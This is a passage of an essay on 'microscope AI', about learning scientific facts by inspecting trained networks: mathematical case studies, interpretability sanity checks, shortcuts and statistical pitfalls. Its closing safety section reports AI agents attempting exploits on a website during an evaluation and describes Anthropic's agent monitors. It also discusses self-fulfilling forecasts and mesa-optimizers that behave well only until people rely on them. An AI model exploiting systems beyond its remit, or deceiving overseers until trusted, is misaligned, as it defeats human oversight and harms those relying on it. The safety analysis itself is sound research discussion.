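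Davis also objects to the phrase "guiding human intuition". In mathematics, intuition means that a concept makes sense to someone, and no teacher would try to produce it by reporting that a pattern holds in 78% of cases and depends mostly on three features. Geordie Williamson, a co-author of the Nature paper, uses the word differently in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023), a survey that is not a direct reply to Davis. He argues that deep learning is most useful for the intuitive parts of the work, such as spotting patterns, guessing where counterexamples might be and choosing what to calculate next. The two views are compatible, because a network can help a mathematician decide where to look even though the mathematician still has to make sense of what is there.

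### Murmurations of elliptic curves

Number theorists made another discovery with the help of simpler models. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, where a and b are whole numbers. Its rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many, and a curve of higher rank has infinitely many. The rank is hard to compute, but it is easy to count the solutions in remainders after division by a prime number p. The count is usually close to p, and number theorists record the difference as

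aₚ = p + 1 − (number of solutions)

where the count includes one extra point "at infinity".

*Mathematical Data Science* (2025), co-written by Kyu-Hwan Lee, one of the discoverers, describes how the work began. Lee, Yang-Hui He, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov collected 16,000 curves of rank 0 and 16,000 of rank 1, and trained models to use the values of aₚ to distinguish the two groups. The models did this well. To look for the structure in the values that made this possible, the researchers used principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most.

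The decisive step was to average aₚ at each prime over many curves of the same rank and similar complexity. The averages rose and fell in regular waves, and the waves for rank 0 and rank 1 were out of phase. The team called them murmurations, after the shifting flocks of starlings. Studying curves one by one would not have revealed the waves, because a single curve's values look irregular.

Interpretability tools played a limited part in the discovery. *Murmurations* (2026), a case study of it, reports that methods such as attribution detect signals in data on elliptic curves, but that the results are often dominated by quantities number theorists already know. One is the Mestre–Nagao sum, a weighted total of the aₚ that has long been used to estimate the rank. The case study credits the discovery to a combination of machine learning and human expertise, in which people chose how to represent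 the curves and what to plot. The models' success gave researchers a reason to keep looking, and they found the waves in the data.

Mathematicians have since proved that murmurations exist in related families. Nina Zubrilina proved this for modular forms, a much larger class of objects that includes a counterpart for every elliptic curve, and Jonathan Bober and colleagues proved a version for another family of modular forms. *BSD Invariants and Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (2026) cites both results. They do not prove the original pattern for elliptic curves, which correspond to only a small fraction of modular forms, because an average over the whole class may not show what happens within that fraction. In 2025, Will Sawin and Andrew Sutherland proposed an explicit formula for the waves that appear when elliptic curves are ordered by the size of their coefficients, and supported it with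 a theorem about a closely related average.

### Finding an idea and justifying it

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which people establish that it is right. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses this distinction to explain how scientists can learn from networks they do not understand. If a doctor acts on a network's diagnosis, the diagnosis itself needs justifying, so it is a serious problem that nobody can follow the network's reasoning. The knot theorem avoids this problem because its proof does not use the network, and the proof is sound regardless of how Lackenby got the idea.

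Duede argues that even attribution, which the team used to find the three quantities, only saved time. The inputs already had known meanings, so the team could have trained models on different combinations until it found the best one. This is plausible, since there are only 220 ways to choose three of the twelve inputs. The argument is weaker for permutations, which Duede does not discuss. Nobody could try every subset of a graph with thousands of points, and high accuracy alone would not have suggested that swaps of the first or last item were special. Interpretation seems to have been essential to that discovery, though the proof didn't depend on it.

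Microscope AI in mathematics can therefore tolerate unreliable interpretations. A misleading attribution may waste a month of a mathematician's time, but it can't produce a false theorem if the mathematician insists on a proof. In Duede's other example, a network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the existing theory. Geophysicists then found three known physical quantities that accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. Whether the improved theory is right again doesn't depend on the network's inner workings, but the theory's support has to come from physical reasoning and earthquake data, which are less secure than a proof.

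### A proof that nobody has read

In his account of the knot theorem, Duede assumes that people can follow the proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with no paper in English. The next day, after checks with several programs, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof.

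The proof is long partly by choice. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he made it as long as he could because he could not produce anything readable anyway, and that most of it is probably unnecessary.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has done much to promote Lean, said within days of the release that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes this remark and a lecture by Terence Tao, a leading mathematician. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for what he calls proof digestion, which includes explaining a result and eventually finding "its right proof rather than its first proof".

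Duede has also responded, with the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that proofs have traditionally done more than certify results. Mathematicians could understand them, share them and use their ideas elsewhere, and anyone with enough training could check them personally. This is consistent with Duede's earlier view. In 2022, the network could be opaque because people understood the proof, but now the proof is opaque too.

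A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be useful even if nobody understood it, so "empty" is too strong. Many papers in number theory assume the hypothesis, and their conclusions would no longer depend on an unproved assumption. Mathematicians could use those conclusions without understanding the proof.

After a computer check, people still need to understand the statement that the program has checked. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog about Lean, examined the papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with Lean code, and three of the papers without it have since been retracted because of a sign error. But the blog also found, as quoted by TheHigherGeometer (2026), that for about 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one case, the paper's topic is a conjecture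 from 1960, and the main theorem in the code is a corollary. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, so experts can easily check that the proof is of the right statement.

### What a pattern offers and what a proof offers

A mathematical pattern can hold in many cases and still be false. The first conjecture about knots held in more than a million examples, but a three-strand twist refuted it. Only a proof could have shown that the repaired version was true. A checked proof gives this assurance even if it is unreadable.

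The knot project gave mathematicians a new concept, the slope, which can be stated in one line and used to think about other problems. The Riemann proof has not done this so far. The project also raised the question of how the signature relates to the slope, which nobody had asked because the slope had not been defined. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, had been open since 1859. In cases like the knot project, a model's main contribution is to show that two things are related at all.

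Researchers can find patterns this way only for some problems. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that researchers must be able to generate many examples, and that the pattern must be visible in examples small enough to compute. Knots and elliptic curves meet both conditions. A network has little to learn from when a conjecture is about a single object, or when all its exceptions are far too large to compute.

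Mathematicians can now also get readable ideas from what a model writes, without looking inside it. Esposito and colleagues did this with two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. They disclose that the models suggested both the statement and the proof of one of their theorems. The models also suggested a formula without a proof, and a sketch of how to prove a weaker result. The paper leaves out the weaker result, but the sketch helped the mathematicians prove the formula.

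A long formal proof may be easier to study than a network, because every line has an exact meaning and anyone who simplifies a passage can have a computer check that the proof still works. Nobody can check a description of a neuron so conclusively. But there may be less to discover in the Riemann proof than people hoped. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that it apparently needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching further ahead than any person could. Zador is not a mathematician and based the analysis on automated tools. If the comparison is right, the proof may contain no single idea that explains why the hypothesis is true, and mathematicians who want one may have to find it themselves.

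## From a pattern in a model to a fact about the world

Scientists who find a pattern inside a model of eyes, genes or judges can't confirm it with anything as decisive as a proof. Each test in biology is slow, expensive and only partly informative, as Fang, Li and colleagues write in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), so scientists have to build a case from several weaker checks.

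Suppose researchers train a network to detect a disease from scans, find a feature that responds to small bright spots, and announce that the spots are a sign of the disease. They are making several claims at once, and each could be wrong for a different reason.

| Question | Typical failure | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network really use the spots? | The method would highlight them in any network | Apply it to a network with random weights |
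| Would another network use them? | They are an accident of one training run | Train again from a different starting point |
| Is the link with the disease more than luck? | Among thousands of features, some fit by chance | Correct for the number of tests, then test on new data |
| Does the link hold elsewhere? | The spots come from one hospital's scanner | Test on data that other people collected differently |
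| Do the spots help cause the disease? | Something else causes both | Run an experiment |

### Readings that do not depend on what the network learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps of an image classifier depend on what the classifier has learned. They replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map that explained why the trained network classified an image as a bird should change completely. Maps based on plain gradients did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized.

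In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them. If a map of a CT scan looks the same after the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis. Guided backpropagation still highlighted parts of the images that a person would find plausible.

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no training. People expect an explanation to pick out the object, so an outline of the object can look like an explanation even when it explains nothing. In a photograph of a retina, an edge detector would mark the blood vessels and the rim of the optic disc, the same structures that Poplin and colleagues' heat maps highlighted. Those heat maps may still be right, but they would be better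 evidence if a network with random weights produced different ones.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the result of such a test depends on the images. In a picture of a single object, there is little else to highlight. When pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave clearly different maps for a random network. A method that fails on ordinary photographs may therefore work on another task. Researchers could test this by adding an artificial mark to the scans with one label and checking whether the method highlights it.

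Features inside a network can mislead people in a similar way. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models of up to 7 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many cases, especially with larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models.

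A likely reason is that a random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find an easily described feature for that word. When Heap and colleagues replaced the input words with fresh random numbers at every occurrence, the scores fell to near chance. The range of words that features respond to did separate the models. In later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider range of words, while in random models most stayed tied to one or a few. A good description therefore shows that a feature has a pattern, but that pattern may already have been in the input.

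This problem affects some methods more than others. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched individual dimensions of three language models for features and repeated the search on untrained versions. The unsupervised search found nothing in two of the untrained models. In the third it found one "feature", which responded to unrelated words such as "widely" and "itched". *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained autoencoder with a random one that has the same number of features and nearly the same number active at once. The trained features gave better matches under a rule the researchers had fixed in advance.

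Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four autoencoder designs on it. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features each, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This is a problem for microscope AI because people are more likely to have overlooked a rare pattern than a common one.

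Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for precise edits to the model, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders. The comparison is a little unfair to the ordinary autoencoders because, in the variant that matched them on interpretability, each feature's direction could move until its cosine with the starting direction fell to 0.8. That leaves plenty of room for learning in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions. The results still show that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

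Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, used such controls when searching for physics in a trained model. Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider can produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. The Particle Transformer sorts simulated jets into ten classes according to what produced them. Neeraj and Sarkar trained autoencoders on the model's activations and, as controls, on those of an untrained copy and on real activations scrambled so that each number kept its usual range of values but lost its relation to the others.

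They then removed features one at a time and measured how much the output changed. The trained network clearly contained something the controls lacked. In the last layer before the network pools the particles, 7.5% of its features had an effect that passed their test, compared with 0.37% for the scrambled activations and 0.27% for the untrained network.

Another of Neeraj and Sarkar's controls shows why a researcher should also test a method on something that cannot matter. The direction a jet points around the beam is irrelevant, because the network's inputs are the same for every such direction. Yet when they erased all linear information about it from that layer, accuracy fell by 7 percentage points, more than for any of 999 random erasures. They could not explain the drop and, following a rule they had set beforehand, made no claims from that method at that layer.

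### Equally accurate networks with different insides

A reading can describe one network perfectly and still report an accident of its training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain how with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so the number of infected people I changes at the rate

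dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

where β is how many people each infected person infects per day and D is how many days that person stays infectious. If β = 0.3 and D = 10, infections grow by 0.2 per person per day. They grow at exactly the same rate if β = 0.4 and D = 5, so early data cannot tell these two models apart. But in the first model 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second only 15%. Someone who fitted the model to early data and then read off β would get a number that depended on where the fitting procedure happened to start.

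D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that predict equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines their starting weights and other random choices. The standard deviation of the classifiers' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. Ten networks that detected diabetic eye disease also differed more on photographs from a type of camera not in their training data than on the standard test set.

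The genetic example from D'Amour and colleagues is closer to microscope AI. People tend to inherit neighbouring genetic variants together in clusters, so a model can use one variant in a cluster as a stand-in for another. The researchers built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different set of variants, one from each cluster. The models did about equally well on British participants in UK Biobank, but their accuracy varied widely on the other participants and was only weakly correlated with their accuracy on the British ones (a rank correlation of 0.135). Linear models are among the easiest models to read, yet a geneticist who read one of these would get a list of variants without knowing which affect eye pressure and which are merely inherited with those that do.

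Training several networks and comparing them would show how arbitrary the list is, but the comparison can mislead. If all the training data contain the same shortcut, every network will probably learn it. A real cause may also appear in only some networks because the others use another variable that predicts just as well, so a pattern that varies between networks needs more evidence but isn't necessarily false.

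The sparse autoencoders used to inspect a network also vary from run to run. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two autoencoders trained with different seeds share fewer features when they are larger and more when they train longer. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that in autoencoders with 16,384 features, only about 20% had a close match in another run, even after training on 200 million activations. That percentage was still rising with training, so a low match rate is partly a result of short training.

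*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a more hopeful account, in which individual features often fail to reappear but the space of directions they jointly cover does, much as two surveyors can cover the same field with grids laid at different angles. Neeraj and Sarkar's results fit this account. Few of their individual features recurred, even with five times as much data. But when they removed all the features related to a jet's mass at once, accuracy fell by 4 to 9 percentage points in every run, compared with 0.5 to 1.7 points for random groups with similar activity. The network relies on mass or something closely related, though no single feature can be identified as the mass feature.

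A group of related features is therefore often a safer basis for a scientific hypothesis than one striking feature, but it makes the hypothesis vaguer. Physicists can easily recognise that a group of features has "something to do with mass" because they already have the concept of mass. Recognising this would be much harder if they didn't.

### Sixteen thousand candidates

A faithful and stable feature may still appear related to a disease by chance. In a hypothetical example, an autoencoder has 16,000 features, 20 of which are really related to the disease. Researchers test every feature on patient data using the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so an unrelated feature passes 5% of the time. Their study is large enough for a related feature to pass 80% of the time. They then retest the features that passed on new patients, and retest those that pass again on another new group.

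| Independent tests passed | Real features left | False features left | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 15,980 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 16 | 799 | 2% |
| 2 | 13 | 40 | 24% |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 84% |

After one test, the researchers have 815 "significant" features, almost all of them false. Testing these in the laboratory would take about 51 experiments for every real feature confirmed. After two tests it would take about four, and after three, just over one. When each experiment takes a year, the project is feasible only if quicker tests remove most of the false features first.

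Researchers with only one set of patients can make the threshold stricter instead. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 ÷ 16,000, or about 0.000003. This removes nearly all the false features, but a real feature that passes the ordinary test 80% of the time would pass this one only about 3% of the time, so the researchers would expect to find fewer than one of the 20.

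Neeraj and Sarkar reached much the same position. They required a feature to affect the output, to vary with a known physical quantity such as the jet's mass, and to reappear when they retrained the autoencoder.

| Requirement | Features left |
|---|---|
| Active often enough to test | 12,211 |
| Affects the output | 917 |
| Also follows a known quantity | 259 |
| Also reappears in another run | 37 |
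| Also comes from an autoencoder whose features recur more often than the controls' | 16 |
| Passes after correction for the number of tests | 0 |

The network may still contain physics despite the result of zero. If the 12,211 features had behaved like those from scrambled activations, only about 45 would have passed the first requirement, so most of the 917 that passed probably affect the output more than chance would explain. Neeraj and Sarkar cannot say with confidence which ones.

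The researchers originally planned to compare the effect of each feature with the effect of random directions of the same strength. By that standard, 58 features would have met all the requirements, and a less careful study could have reported them as discoveries. But when the researchers checked the comparison, ordinary features passed it between 9% and 63% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Most random directions miss the small part of the activations that the network's output depends on, so almost any feature seems to have a large effect by comparison. The researchers replaced the test before applying it to the real features, and tried the new one on the controls first.

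Keeping the three groups of patients separate helps researchers rule out patterns that depend on one hospital's quirks, since hospitals differ and such a pattern should fail at the next one. On purely statistical grounds, researchers could instead pool three equally large groups, apply the strict threshold once, and expect to find 11 or 12 of the 20 real features with almost no false ones.

If all the hospitals share a quirk, repeating the test doesn't help. Suppose 30 more of the features respond to something that goes along with the disease in every data set, such as the way technicians position very ill patients. These features are as likely to pass each test as the real ones, so about 15 survive all three rounds. The researchers then have 27 candidates, but only 10 are real.

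### Shortcuts and leakage

Networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays show how strong such quirks can be. In 2020, many teams took their positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical network. Its negative images were 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital, and its positive images were 408 X-rays that volunteers had collected from scientific publications and websites. Any difference between the sources, medical or not, would help the network give the right answer.

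The network did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained it on the Spanish images, whose positives and negatives came from the same region, and it did badly on the first collection. Simpler networks also did worse on images from the collection they weren't trained on.

Heat maps suggested what had gone wrong. They often highlighted the lungs, but also the corners of the image, the shoulders, and the small letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right. To test whether the network relied on the letters, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less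 effect. The heat maps had correctly shown that the network used the letters, but the letters don't help a doctor diagnose COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a network at a new hospital may not reveal a shortcut that also works there. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray at almost any hospital. If more men than women tested positive everywhere, a network could use sex to predict COVID-19 and still do well at the new hospital without detecting any sign of disease in the lungs. The researchers also found that, in both collections, patients who tested positive were positioned differently from those who tested negative.

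The researchers could tell from the drop in performance that something was wrong, but they needed to inspect the model with heat maps and altered images to find out what. Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to respond only to one irrelevant property of an X-ray, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, a model could use that property as a shortcut. This was true of COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not of three collections that medical professionals had put together. The method can only find shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

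The better remedy is to collect the data differently. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases, and that doctors help identify what else might differ between them. They found that improving the data made much more difference than improving the network's design.

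Simulated data can contain shortcuts too. Neeraj and Sarkar used a version of the Particle Transformer that was meant to receive only the particles' motion, without labels identifying their types. Yet many of its features responded specifically to muons, which are heavier relatives of electrons. The simulation had used each particle's exact mass to calculate its energy, so the network could probably recognise a muon by comparing its energy with its momentum. Setting all the masses to zero lowered accuracy from about 75% to 64%, although part of that drop may have occurred because the altered inputs were unlike any in the training data.

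With unlimited random comparisons, only a muon feature might have met all the study's requirements. This feature, the best supported in the study, probably reflects how the simulation stores its particles. The best simple model using 108 quantities already known to physicists classified 60% of the jets correctly, while the network classified 75% correctly. This gap may come from information about particle type rather than undiscovered physics. It was largest for the classes where knowing the type of particle helps most, and the network could partly infer the type from the masses.

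A more mundane reason a network can look better than it is is leakage, where information that would not be available in real use gets into training or testing. For instance, if one photograph of a patient is in the training set and another is in the test set, a network can recognise the patient instead of the disease. Researchers can also leak information by using all their data to choose the ten most promising of a thousand measurements before setting some of the data aside for a test. Even if all the measurements are noise, the ten will seem to work, because the researchers chose them partly for how well they fit the test data.

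*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collects 20 papers from 17 fields that reported errors in their own field's use of machine learning. The errors all involved leakage and affected 329 studies in total, which the review presents as a lower bound. Leakage is especially damaging for microscope AI because a network's accuracy is often the only reason to think there is something to find. If the networks that predict sex from retinas had owed their accuracy to leakage, researchers could have spent years looking for a pattern that did not exist.

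### What only an experiment can show

A pattern can be real, stable and present at every hospital, and still not be a cause. Suppose half the population is old. Spots appear in the scans of 80% of old people and 20% of young people. The disease affects 40% of old people and 10% of young people, and the spots have nothing to do with it. Then

- of the people with spots, 34% have the disease
- of the people without spots, 16% have it

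A network whose only input is the spots should use them to predict the disease. Attribution would correctly show that its score depends on the spots, and removing the feature would correctly lower the score. But if a surgeon removed the spots from a random group of people, 25% would still have the disease, the same as in the whole population.

Interventions on a network are causal tests, but they measure effects on the network's output. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters, for example, moving a letter changed the predicted odds a millionfold without changing the patient. Editing a feature inside the network doesn't change the patient either.

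Philosophers and statisticians write the difference as P(disease | spots) versus P(disease | do(spots)). The first is how common the disease is among people who have spots, and a network can learn it from records. The second is how common the disease would be if someone gave people spots regardless of their age or anything else. To measure that, researchers have to decide who gets the spots, ideally at random, so that old and young people are equally likely to get them. Inspecting the network can't replace this experiment, because the network learned from records in which age affected who had spots.

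Researchers can sometimes adjust for age by comparing old people only with old people. In the example, this would show that the spots are harmless. Such adjustment works only for causes that researchers have thought of and measured, while random assignment also balances the unknown ones. When Avsec and colleagues edited DNA in mouse cells to test their network's rules, they chose which letters to change, so differences between naturally occurring sequences could not explain the result.

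Many discoveries are useful even if they don't identify a cause. A blood marker that results from a disease can help doctors diagnose it, but they would be wrong to expect that treating the marker will make the disease go away.

### How much it matters that the network is opaque

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to learning from a network is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. She thinks people worry too much about whether scientists understand the inside of a model.

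Sullivan's main example is much simpler than a neural network. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a checkerboard with two types of coin, standing for people of two races. A coin stays where it is if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own type, and otherwise moves to the nearest free square. After enough moves, the board is segregated, even though no coin needed most of its neighbours to be of its own type. Schelling's model shows that mild preferences could produce segregated cities. It doesn't show whether they actually do, since laws and discrimination could explain real segregation without them. Researchers supplied some limited evidence about people's real preferences only many years later, and Sullivan thinks the model couldn't explain anything about real cities without this evidence.

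People can learn from the simulation without knowing how a programmer wrote it, or whether there was a program at all. Sullivan concludes that a hidden inner process does not by itself prevent understanding. Scientists might similarly use a network that predicts a disease to learn how the disease could be related to the network's inputs, but they would need further research to establish how it actually is related.

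Critics accept this only for a weak sense of understanding. They think scientists need to understand a model to explain a phenomenon with it. The checkerboard example seems to support their view, because everyone knows the rule that moves the coins and only the details of the program are hidden. With a neural network, nobody knows the rule itself, and it is hard to collect evidence for a rule one cannot state. Sullivan has since written that what matters is the higher-level features a model relies on rather than its inner details. This narrows the disagreement considerably, since microscope AI mostly tries to find those features.

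Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with simplified models such as Schelling's and treats networks as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity but not what produces it, as Kepler's ellipses do. This seems a better description of most of the networks in earlier sections, including the transformers that predicted orbits by fitting ellipses. People who inspect a network begin with the data Schelling lacked, but they still have to find a mechanism, which he had from the start.

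Sullivan is right about where most of the evidence has to come from, but the COVID-19 networks show that opacity can hide a broken link. They appeared to have strong empirical support until inspection showed that the support was for a connection between COVID-19 and the letters on an X-ray.

Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett argued in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI tools can make scientists believe they understand more than they do. Scientists may think they can explain something because a tool can predict it, or think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tool can test. They may also think the tool is objective, although people chose its data and its task. If a whole field adopts the same tools, its members may stop noticing questions those tools can't address.

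Microscope AI seems to respond to the first of these problems, since it aims to give people an explanation instead of a prediction. It can also make the problem worse, because a heat map that outlines the right organ or a feature with a tidy label feels like an explanation but can come from a network that has learned nothing. The best defence is to test people on new cases, as Delavari and colleagues did with ophthalmologists and Schut and colleagues did with grandmasters.

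The worry about neglected questions is harder to answer. Networks need a lot of data, so inspecting them favours subjects that already have large collections of scans, sequences or recorded choices. Checking individual findings would not reveal this bias, because it affects which findings people look for.

### When to call a finding a discovery

Interpretability researchers increasingly ask each other for claims that others can reproduce and that evidence could refute, as Barez and colleagues note. For a claim about the world, the least that should be required is roughly this:

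1. Researchers state the pattern so that others can measure it without the network, and fix that statement before they look at the data for the final test.
2. They report how many patterns they tried, and correct for that number.
3. The pattern holds in at least one independent cohort that is large enough to give a useful estimate. Each place that contributes data supplies people both with and without the condition, and the researchers check the most likely shortcuts.
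4. If they say that the pattern causes something, they support this with an experiment or, where an experiment is impossible, with other evidence against the likely alternatives.

The list leaves out tests of faithfulness and retraining because they aren't needed to show that a pattern holds in the world. If bright spots predict a disease in thousands of new patients, they do so whether or not the network used them. Running those tests first mainly saves money, because a larger share of the hypotheses that reach the expensive tests then pass them.

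They become essential when the claim is partly about the network. Researchers who say that a network discovered the spots need to show that the network used them, and didn't just prompt the researchers to make a guess. The same applies if they want to infer that the method's other readings are trustworthy, or if a hospital plans to use the network because it supposedly relies on the spots.

The first requirement excludes features that nobody can describe, even useful ones. Such a feature may be valuable in a diagnostic tool if it predicts a disease, and other teams can test whether its activation predicts the disease in their patients. Those tests would validate the output of a measuring device, but people would not yet know what the device measures. This is still true of most of what networks can detect in a photograph of the retina.

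By this standard, the rule that Dalal and colleagues found for the Hippo pathway can reasonably be called a discovery, because they could state it as a relation between DNA motifs and test it in cells. The link between fragment length and Alzheimer's meets the first requirement, since anyone with sequenced blood samples can measure the fragments, but it doesn't meet the third, because the second cohort of 25 people was too small.

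## Whether inspecting models is safer than deploying agents, and whether it can compete

A well-confirmed discovery shows that people can learn from a microscope. It does not show that a microscope is safer than an agent, which was Olah's reason for proposing the idea. The case for its safety rests on four claims:

1. A system that takes no actions cannot pursue goals in the world.
2. Training a network to predict need not produce a network that has goals.
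3. If a network did acquire goals, people would find them by inspecting it before it did any harm.
4. People can use the resulting knowledge safely.

### Influence without action

Agents can do damage because they can act. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, lists a report on its publications page, *Our latest work*, about three events in October 2026. In these events, AI agents attempted exploits on Epoch's website during another organisation's alignment evaluation. A network that people only inspect could not have done this, because it is not connected to any website.

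Companies that deploy agents also have to monitor them, which microscope AI doesn't require because it makes no decisions. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic monitors its own agents. One system checks actions before the agents carry them out. In August 2026 it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read roughly the 50 most urgent.

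But a system can affect the world through the people who read its output. Suppose a model forecasts bank failures and customers see the forecasts. If it predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Scoring the model on such events during training rewards it for forecasts that make themselves come true. Training on records of past years avoids this problem, because no forecast can change those records.

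Byrnes argued that a microscope is safe because it does not model the consequences of its outputs. A system can't manipulate people on purpose unless it chooses what to show them for the effect it will have. An agent has to choose its outputs for their effects, since even a robot vacuum must predict what its motor commands will do. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger similarly distinguishes a "myopic" model, which determines its output by a fixed standard, from one that determines its output by the consequences.

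Byrnes suggested building the display separately, which would help keep a microscope on the safe side of this line, but he considered it an open question whether the network could be trained safely. He half-joked about training it in an underground bunker, then cutting the power and digging out the computer to inspect it. Even then, he noted, an ambitious system could have left traps on the hard drive for whoever read it. Someone else had suggested telling the network nothing about our universe. Byrnes replied that this might be safer but would make the network much less useful, since it could not learn what causes Alzheimer's disease.

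### Whether a predictor can acquire goals

Byrnes's traps are a danger only if the network has an objective of its own. Training is a search for weights that reduce the network's errors, and the trained network may itself run a search, comparing options and picking the one that scores best on some objective. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimizer in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Its objective can differ from the training objective. For example, if the exit is green in every training maze, the network may learn to look for green things instead of exits.

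The worst case is a mesa-optimizer that understands it is in training and behaves well only until people rely on it. Most proposals for safe AI are meant to ensure that any mesa-optimizer has a good objective, whereas the strict recipe for microscope AI is meant to avoid producing a mesa-optimizer at all. Hubinger counts this as a major benefit because nobody then has to judge whether an objective is good.

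One might expect a pure predictor to have no objective beyond accuracy. Hubinger's doubt about this comes from an argument by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about an idealised predictor. This predictor considers every computer program that reproduces the data so far and gives each one the weight

2^(−L)

where L is the program's length in bits. The programs then vote on what comes next, so the shortest ones that fit have the most influence.

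Christiano argues that some short programs may describe whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve. If those beings guessed that someone was using such a predictor, they could make their program's output match the data until a prediction mattered, and then change it to suit themselves. Nobody could detect this from the earlier data, because their program would have predicted all of it correctly. If their program were 990 bits long and the one that kept predicting correctly were 1,000, the predictor would give theirs 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much weight.

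Hubinger concludes that a perfect predictor could well be hostile, but does not think this rules out microscope AI. Nobody can build a perfect predictor, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, and realistic approximations might be completely fine. The argument gives little reason to worry about a network that predicts eye disease, but it does show that a model isn't guaranteed to be safe just because it only makes predictions.

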